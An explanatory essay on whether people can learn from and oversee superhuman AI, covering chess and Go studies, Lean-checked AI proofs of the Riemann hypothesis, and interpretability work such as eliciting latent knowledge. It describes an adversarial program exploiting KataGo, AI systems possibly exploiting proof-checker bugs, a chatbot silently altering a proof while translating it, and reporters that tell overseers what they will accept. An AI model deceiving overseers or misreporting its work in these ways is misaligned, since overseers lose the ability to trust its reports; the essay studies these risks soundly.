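Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero's network would treat them as the same idea. The grandmaster may have learned something from the examples that nobody in the study could state, much as Polanyi's medical students learned to recognise diseases by seeing patients. Such knowledge could help a player find moves, but an overseer who acquired it could not easily explain a decision to anyone else.

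The five concepts on which nobody improved are harder to interpret. With four puzzles before and four after, one missed move can turn a small gain into no change. The researchers mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that a player may have overthought some of them. Those concepts may be beyond human players, or the players may just have needed more examples.

### What the chess study leaves open

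The study had no human control group, such as another four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to ordinary difficult positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did make this comparison with their student networks. Networks that studied a concept's prototypes did much better than networks that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the prototype-trained networks also improved more on random positions. Some of the benefit therefore came from the prototypes being good general training material, and the same could be true for people.

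The grandmasters may also have learned to expect surprising moves. Someone who has seen a dozen solutions in which the obvious move is wrong will start to look past it. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think top players, who constantly look for unusual ideas, are less susceptible than others. They could have tested this by adding positions where the obvious move was best. A player who had learned only to distrust obvious moves would have done worse on those.

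The concepts were also unusually easy to teach, because each had already passed a teaching test with a network. So we can't use the eight successes out of 13 to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. We also can't use the small share of candidates that passed the filters, since the discarded ones included familiar ideas and vectors that described nothing useful.

Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's solution. A different move that was nearly as good got no credit, while AlphaZero's move got full credit even if the grandmaster chose it for a bad reason. They present the study as a proof of concept, which seems right. The results make it likely that examples from a superhuman program can help the best human players, but they can't show how much the examples help or how long the benefit lasts.

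### Seeing the program's moves or questioning it

Go offers far more data. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that surprised him and the commentators. Players could see only the moves, and they argued about the reasons behind them. In May 2017 DeepMind retired the program and released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself.

That changed in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could run. Players could analyse their own games with tools built on such programs, which showed the program's candidate moves, each move's estimated chance of winning, and the predicted continuation. A player who disagreed could try another move and see the program's reply.

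Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the time between these two events to study what players learned from. They collected about 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, and measured each move by

gap = estimated chance of winning after the program's choice − estimated chance after the player's move

The gap was the difference between Leela Zero's estimated chance of winning after its own choice and after the player's move, so estimates of 60 and 57 per cent gave a gap of 3 points. The average gap was 3.5 points, but half of the moves were within 1.7 points of the program's choice. Losing players had slightly larger gaps than winning players, so the measure loosely tracks success against human opponents.

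The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. Once players could run the programs themselves, it clearly narrowed in the first 50 moves of a game, but showed no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle of a game may be too complicated, and vary too much from game to game, for players to find general lessons.

South Korean professionals doing military service provided a comparison group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, during which they can rarely play in tournaments and have little access to a powerful computer. After October 2017, players with access to the programs closed the gap by 0.28 points more than those in the military. Between AlphaGo's victory and that date, the difference was only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no clear decline, so military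 life alone probably didn't cause the later difference.

This comparison supports the claim that the programs improved play, but it is weaker evidence that questioning a program works better than watching it. Both estimates are uncertain, and the difference between 0.08 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Players may also have needed more than 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, and for most of that time they had only a few of its games to study. Men in the army went without both the programs and conversations with colleagues who were learning from them.

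Shin and colleagues describe the tools as showing the AI's reasoning process. That overstates what they show, because they gave players a percentage and a likely continuation, but no principle explaining why a move was good. Using them was more like getting advice from the Moscow physicist Checkhov, whose suggestions the Glasgow team could see working. Players could use a program to check their own mistakes as often as they liked, and they may have worked out the principles for themselves.

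### New moves, and moves that did not copy the program

Players could have improved their openings just by memorising what the programs recommended. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to evaluate up to the first 60 moves of each game.

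The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. For decades this move came later and later, as expected when the records grow, but it suddenly came earlier after the programs arrived.

A small table can summarize the paper's regression, with move quality measured in percentage points of winning chance relative to familiar moves played before the programs arrived.

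| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before superhuman programs, new moves were noticeably worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were almost as good, having improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as familiar moves. This fits the idea that the programs encouraged players to experiment successfully. It doesn't show that novelty caused the improvement, since players who understood the game better would also find better new moves.

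Four further results count against memorisation as the whole explanation:

- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too.
- Quality rose for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply.
- Players responded better after an opponent departed from the program's recommended sequence.
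- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had been played before 2016. The rise in novelty barely changed, so most of it did not come from copying those games.

The first result is not decisive, because the tools show several good moves and different programs prefer different ones. A player could copy a recommendation from Leela Zero that KataGo ranks second. The result for moves 21 to 50 is stronger, but memorisation could explain part of it. Go players memorise standard corner sequences, which turn up even in games where the board as a whole is new. A professional who learned better sequences from a program would therefore improve even in a position nobody had seen before. But the player still has to judge which sequence suits the rest of the board, so players probably learned some judgement along with a lot of new patterns.

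### Could these players oversee the programs?

The best players learned something from the programs, but most of the gap between them and the programs remained. The four grandmasters still chose a different move from AlphaZero in 27 of 51 puzzles that illustrated concepts they had just studied. Go professionals improved their openings but, in the Korean data, not their middle game, where they were furthest behind.

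Go professionals clearly improved their play much more by receiving a program's answers than by learning from it. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online match. Shin and colleagues found that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 points in her other games, so copying the program cut her gap by about 1.3 points. Among other professionals, access to programs for study reduced the gap by about 0.3 points more than it fell for players without access. The comparison is imprecise because it relies on one young player's match.

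An overseer only has to judge a move that the program proposes, which is usually easier than finding the best move. Once the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions, they could often appreciate them, and one called an idea very nice but hard to spot. But they knew that the solutions came from a much stronger player. The chess study did not include a test closer to oversight, in which a grandmaster would see AlphaZero's choice and a plausible losing move, each with a persuasive continuation, and decide which to approve.

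Knowing where a program will go wrong is a different skill from playing well. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. Ordinary players could beat their program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones.

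Professionals had been studying programs like KataGo for about five years by then, but it took another program to expose this weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to exploit it and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Years of learning good moves from the programs had not taught people to predict this failure, though they could learn to once they had seen it.

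A player who doubts one program's move can check it against another program, which may justify trusting the move even if the player doesn't understand it. But the ring trick that beat KataGo also worked against other leading Go programs, so an overseer who compared KataGo's judgement with theirs could have found that they agreed even though all of them were wrong.

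## Mathematicians and machine proofs they cannot yet read

A Go player who doubts a program's move can check it with another program, but both programs may make the same mistake. Mathematicians have a better option, because a computer can check a fully written-out proof step by step even if nobody understands it. In November 2026 they relied on such a check for the Riemann hypothesis, which many of them regard as the most important problem in mathematics.

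### What a proof assistant checks

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has far too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2m, is even. They have to supply a number whose double is 2k + 2m, namely k + m, and a series of steps showing that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean accepts the proof if every step is an axiom or follows from something already proved. If they supplied k × m instead, no valid series of steps would exist, and Lean would reject the attempt.

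Every Lean proof has to pass a final check by the kernel, a small program inside Lean, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. People therefore have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author, who may be a careful mathematician or an AI system that tried thousands of wrong proofs before it found one that passed.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called zeta, that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. Riemann guessed that all these other points lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½.

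This guess, the Riemann hypothesis, had no proof until 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published one that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes leaving a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. The release consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code.

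The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had no paper for mathematicians to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who read 20 pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, for 250 days a year would need 50 years to finish. A version a quarter as long would still take more than 12 years.

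Length is only part of the difficulty. Anthropic reports that in an earlier project, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who wanted to know why that theorem was true could instead study the human proof from the 1990s, but there was no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that on a first look the argument seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of links between number theory and other fields. Few people know that material well enough to follow even a good summary.

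### Buzzard's four questions

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posed nine days earlier in a post on his blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). He meant the questions for any proof that comes with Lean code, especially code written by AI.

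| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the export |

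The answer to the second question can determine who is able to check a proof. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could finish only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer in his position would depend on the developer for the computer needed to check the developer's work.

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs and found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner describes a worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen one do this without being asked. Still, he built a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

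One of the first people to run these checks was Andrew Sutherland of MIT. His log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had written the proof. This conflict of interest would be serious if his were the only report, but many others compiled the code, and several checkers came from outside groups.

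### What people still had to read

No program could answer Buzzard's first question, because only people know what they meant by the Riemann hypothesis. He illustrates the danger of a formal statement that differs from the intended one with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c range over ℕ, which in Lean includes zero. That formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

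A formal statement that is false because it is stronger than intended would be harmless in practice, since nobody could prove it and the failure would lead people to re-examine it. A statement weaker than the intended one is worse, because it may have an easy proof that passes every check.

A single symbol can cause either kind of mistake. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state Alpöge's theorems and examines what would happen without each clause. For Dirichlet L-functions, the statement covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. One of these functions is (1 − 2⁻ˢ) × zeta(s), which equals zero at about s = 9.06i, whose real part is exactly 0. If the statement had also covered zeros with real part 0, this one would have made it false. If it had covered only real parts between 0.4 and 0.6, it could have been true while leaving out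 most of what mathematicians wanted to know.

Twenty lines are few enough for many people to examine, and the line about zeta came from a library that others had examined closely. Other statements need far more lines. Buzzard points to a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The definitions behind the machine-checked classification of finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, which protects well against a false statement but less well against one that is too weak.

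A correct formal statement can also differ from the main result of the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

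A problem's wording can mislead even careful readers. OpenAI announced in September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. If so, a checker would confirm that the proof met the terms, but mathematicians would still disagree about whether it answered their question.

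### Digesting a proof

On the day of the Riemann release, Alpöge and his collaborators also announced two AI-assisted results about fluids. Tao ranked all three by how well people had "digested" them.

The most digested proof showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. It came with a paper that people could read. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, had a paper that was only technically readable, but experts could see the strategy, which they had expected. The strategy was to compute a solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close by. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it came only as Lean code, although Tao noted that people could at least ask its author for help.

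All three results had formal proofs, so the order reflects what people could do with each one. Someone who knows the strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof can guess which other equations it might work for. Nobody outside the project could make that kind of guess from the Riemann proof on the day it appeared.

Tao had set out why this matters a few months earlier. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, breaks problem-solving into five stages:

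1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The field absorbs it into textbooks and standard theory.

In the last stage, which Tao calls the slowest and most valuable, a theorem gets its "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians restate the theorem in its natural generality, connect it to related results and often find a much shorter argument. Afterwards, a student may learn in an afternoon what took the discoverer years.

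AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the later ones, so proofs pile up waiting for the later stages. If specialists could digest ten results a month, a release of 377 would keep them busy for more than three years. The people who submit the proofs may not be able to help, since some who sent AI-written proofs to a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős said they weren't qualified to check them.

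Better writing by AI would clear part of the backlog, but Tao warns that a proof can also be too polished. When people write up a hard argument, the difficult steps usually show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. A text that presents every step as equally easy removes these signs. Tao calls them natural friction and thinks they carry much of a field's tacit knowledge, because they show readers where to slow down. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, annotating them in frustration, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

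This is one outstanding mathematician's experience, and a less determined student might have given up on Bourgain's work. But an AI system could supply much of the same information by recording which steps failed most often, as Collins wanted experimenters to report how hard their work had been.

Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear expert talk about it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

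### When the readable version describes another proof

One possible remedy is to publish a readable paper alongside the Lean code, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that readers of such a paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

They start with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at x = 0, where p equals 1. Asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot returned code that compiled, but it had used the correct factors without mentioning the change. The compiled code therefore did not confirm the original proof.

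An AI system's formal proof can differ from the written argument it is based on. The system usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the system has to depart from it to produce code that Lean accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one step, the paper claims that a bound on a function's derivatives up to four orders higher is enough to control the solution of a related equation, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. This is because the paper adds up a series whose terms shrink like a third power, while the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink like a fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. In the second, deeper mismatch, the Lean code has a different bound for an estimate involving the fluid's pressure and reaches it by a substantially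 different argument.

The Lean code proves the theorem, so neither mismatch casts doubt on it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Both versions of a step may be valid, and a proof rarely needs the sharpest possible estimate. Two differences in a long paper also don't show that the overall strategies differ. But because of these differences, verifying the code doesn't verify the written proof, and anyone reusing one of the paper's lemmas has to check that lemma separately.

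They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in ways that no program could always resolve. That result concerns worst-case texts. In practice, after they told a chatbot where to look, it found each of their two mismatches in a little over three minutes, and they then traced the differences by hand.

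The gap between paper and code is a concrete example of the problem discussed earlier, that an AI system may give overseers a sound argument for a plan it chose for some other reason. Most AI explanations come with no record of the actual reasoning to check them against, but here an overseer can compare the paper with the proof in the code. A program could flag every lemma in the paper that has no exact counterpart in the code.

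### Reading OpenAI's October papers

OpenAI's October release was a large test of whether readers could keep up. It contained 722 papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Torres puts the number of separate results at 377, most of them from a single prompt. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 and complains that OpenAI spread them thinly across hundreds of files.

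Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these results people now understand. One early reaction, a Mastodon post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), said that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. It added that one reader had got a better version of the paper on the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately, by asking Claude to rewrite it. The post reasonably asked why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

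Huiberts has a stronger objection than poor style. She holds that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. A rewriting tool can improve the sentences, but if it misjudges which steps are new, it will direct readers to the wrong steps, and only someone who knows the field can spot the mistake.

Other efforts use AI to help people do more of the thinking. Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) invited people to explore recent arguments about Siegel zeros (hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis) by trying them on an older and more concrete problem. He wanted AI to enhance human understanding instead of replacing it.

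Readers of the Riemann proof have begun by mapping what it contains. One reader matched the steps in Alpöge's account to names in the Lean code and graded each match as clear, plausible or weak. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* displays these matches and uses an automatic classifier to label each file by mathematical field. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading of a file only about half the time, so the labels are a rough guide to where to start.

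AI models have been much quicker at finding faults. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had used different AI models to identify problems in the proof.

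The speed is impressive, though a reported problem may be a misunderstanding or a gap that the author can fill. A person can often judge this quickly because an objection concerns one page, whereas explaining why a proof works requires understanding all of it. The same difference would help an overseer deciding whether to stop a plan, since one confirmed fault may be enough reason to stop it.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

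In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people see why a theorem is true and build on the ideas. The two usually came together in the past, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without grasping the ideas behind it. AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede accept that Lean secures certainty, but say that a real solution needs both.

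De Toffoli and Duede's later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, adds that people should be able to share a proof and, in principle, check it without taking anyone's word for it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes a similar worry about himself. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them.

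Trusting a proof checker is different from trusting an expert, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run several checkers written by different programmers, and the author's reputation doesn't affect the results. Mathematicians already use many theorems from outside their own fields without reading the proofs. A formal check gives them better grounds for trusting those theorems than they had before.

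In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026), who wrote a doctoral thesis on how programmers understand code, says that people who make the wider complaint that AI proofs lack insight are moving the goalposts, deciding that an achievement doesn't count once a machine has managed it. This seems unfair to the mathematicians, because William Thurston wrote in 1994, long before AI could prove anything of interest, that the measure of their success was whether people understood mathematics better.

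Letovsky's other, more useful suggestion is that a proof is easier to understand if it is short relative to a library of ideas the reader already knows. If the same 50-line argument appears 1,000 times in a proof, it takes up 50,000 lines. Stating it once as a lemma and citing it 1,000 times takes about 1,050 lines. An AI system could search for such lemmas, and perhaps for new definitions that shorten many proofs.

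Compressing a 17-million-line proof would make it less daunting, but can shift the difficulty to the library of concepts it relies on. A proof may fit on one page because it cites a concept that takes a year to learn. Having the material better organised for study is real progress, but the reader still has to learn it.

I think "empty triumph" understates what the Riemann proof achieved. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. That guarantee is now unconditional, and nobody has to understand the proof to benefit from it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians still can't use the proof's ideas on the next problem.

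### Why warrant was enough here

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't rely on verified answers alone, because someone who lacks crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They may ask a machine for the wrong theorem and get a flawless proof of it.

This difficulty largely did not arise with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been working with it for more than 160 years and knew what would follow if it were true. The statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had a chance to make it easier. People who could not follow the machine's reasoning could therefore be justified in believing the result, because they understood exactly what it claimed.

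Some safety questions can come close to this. An overseer could ask for a proof that a hospital's software never deletes a patient's record without a doctor's approval. Engineers could state that claim precisely, but not the claim that the software treats patients well. Even for the first claim, somebody would have to write a new statement, perhaps with help from the system under review, and its mistakes would not have been exposed by long use.

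The most dangerous mistakes would again be those that make the statement too weak. If it rules out deleting a record but not overwriting it with blanks, a system could satisfy the statement and still destroy the data. An overseer can look for such gaps without reading the proof, by imagining bad outcomes and checking whether the statement rules each one out. But this works only for outcomes the overseer can think of, and a more capable system may find others.

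## Interpretability when a model's concepts have no human name

An AI system that produces a plan may already have predicted an outcome that its overseer would reject but hasn't thought of. The overseer could ask the system about such outcomes. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, tries to find these predictions even when the system doesn't report them. This is much harder if nothing in the system's internal representation of the world corresponds to the words in the overseer's question.

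### A guarded diamond and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem through an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's many security devices. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. People can judge the video but often can't follow the actions.

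The search could settle on a plan that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To predict that video, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that someone would tamper with the camera. The people watching know what it means for a diamond to be missing, so if they could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

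Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's computations to answer such questions. Trainers would reward correct answers about scenes simple enough for people to judge confidently, and hope that the reporter would also answer truthfully about the rest. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

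| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| A clumsy theft, visible on camera | "No" | "No" |
| A theft behind a perfect fake video | "No" | "Yes, it's there" |

Trainers would mislabel scenes like the last one, so they can't use them for training. On scenes that people label correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. But if people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 training scenes, an honest translator would score 990, while a simulator that copied their mistakes would score 1,000.

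More careful training data helps only up to a point. A trusted person could secretly operate the vault, exploit one of a hundred software flaws, and correctly label a scene that fooled other people. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer thorough enough to check for all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than training one to explain it. For instance, a program that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

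Another option is to reward reporters for being simple or fast. A simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning, while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping gets more complex as the predictor's model of the world grows larger and less like a person's, and eventually the simulator may be the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues find a reward for speed more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though they can't show that this reward would always favor the translator.

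*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, also discusses how trainers could reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical videos but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both. A reporter could still respond to the wrong difference, such as whether the camera's software had changed for some harmless reason.

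All of this reasoning is about imagined systems, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They show that people could not tell from the training results whether training had produced a human simulator, but they don't show that it would.

### When the two pictures of the world don't match

Translation is easy if the predictor records what is at every position in the building. The reporter can search those positions for the diamond, then name the room. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's, and that map may be far more complicated than a search through positions.

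A predictor might represent only atoms, for example, and then "the diamond is in the room" would be a complicated statement about where atoms are. Or it might predict societies from large-scale patterns without representing what any one person wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the network's internal structures as abstractions.

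Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt the machine's picture of the world in place of their own. People might then predict the video very well but no longer be able to find the diamond in their new model. With enough time, they might work out which parts of the model correspond to familiar objects. Christiano and colleagues guess that this could take a few years, much faster than discovering the machine's theory from scratch but still too slow for most decisions.

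In the vault example, people have a concept (a missing diamond) that the machine may not use. Machine-only knowledge poses the opposite problem, because the machine uses a concept that people don't have. An honest reporter would solve the first problem without people having to learn anything, but the second requires them to either learn the new concept or manage without it.

### New words for machine concepts

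In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for machine concepts. They argue that long descriptions are hard to build on, even if ordinary words can describe anything at length. Chess players would struggle to discuss a game without words like "fork" and "pin", and someone with no word for a house could not easily form "houseboat".

Familiar names also encourage people to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name "sentiment neuron" made it easy to assume that the unit matched the human concept of sentiment.

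In a first trial, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim created a new word for what a language model rates as a good answer. The model, an early version of Google's Gemma, wrote several answers to each request and scored them. The researchers then trained the word on the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, the model scored the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The model refused one request for the opposite, about a tiramisu recipe, on safety grounds.

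Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a small Gemma 3 model what its new words meant. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary. Inside the model a word is a list of numbers, and the new one starts as a copy of an unrelated word's list.
2. They collect questions that end with a request for a "[new word] answer", along with answers that show the intended concept, such as answers one sentence long.
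3. They adjust the new word's numbers until the model gives answers of that kind, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They ask the model to define the word or list synonyms.
5. They put the definition in the prompt in place of the word, and see whether the model behaves the same way.

They call the last step plug-in evaluation and score it by

share of the gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) ÷ (training examples − usual behaviour)

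| Concept | New word | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Overusing the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions generally did well, with help from a larger model. Gemma answered a dozen questions about each word, and the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction.

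A synonym can do fairly well in plug-in evaluation and still tell a person little about what the new word means. In an informal trial of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65 per cent of the gap. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but seem unrelated to people. A person told that the new word meant "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it meant "short".

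The evaluation therefore measures whether a definition changes a model's behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues didn't give the definitions to people and ask them to predict what the model would do. Nearly all the concepts were also ones that people had chosen and already understood. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than usual. With the new word in the prompt, the model gave such answers 67 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent when the researchers used examples instead. The word captured something that the examples did not, but people could use it to control the model without knowing what such answers had in common.

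### Teaching by conversation

A name is more useful if a learner can ask about it. Kim and colleagues use the term "agentic interpretability" for having a model teach people about itself while it keeps track of what they know. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles that lead step by step to a new idea it calls "super_chess_37".

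This proposal uses hypothetical examples and has no results for people or models. It would also be hard to test, because each person's replies change the rest of the lesson. No two people receive the same explanation, so researchers can't easily isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest sometimes using language models in place of human learners, while still measuring whether real people do better at some final task. Measuring real people is important because AI judges overrated long explanations in the circuit experiment. Trials of AI tutors did measure what students could do afterwards, but in subjects that people already understood.

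Kim and colleagues warn that a conversation with a deceptive model may miss important behaviour, so they recommend methods that inspect the model's internals for high-stakes cases. Conversation also carries a second risk, because the detailed picture of a person's beliefs that helps a good teacher choose the next lesson is also what the vault's human simulator needs to give answers that the person will accept.

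One proposed way to make deception harder is to alter parts of the model during a conversation and ask it to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could observe directly. It is unknown whether this would expose a very capable model.

### Reading a model's activations in English

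Other researchers translate the model's internal numbers directly instead of conversing with the model. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic has used this method to examine its Claude models before release.

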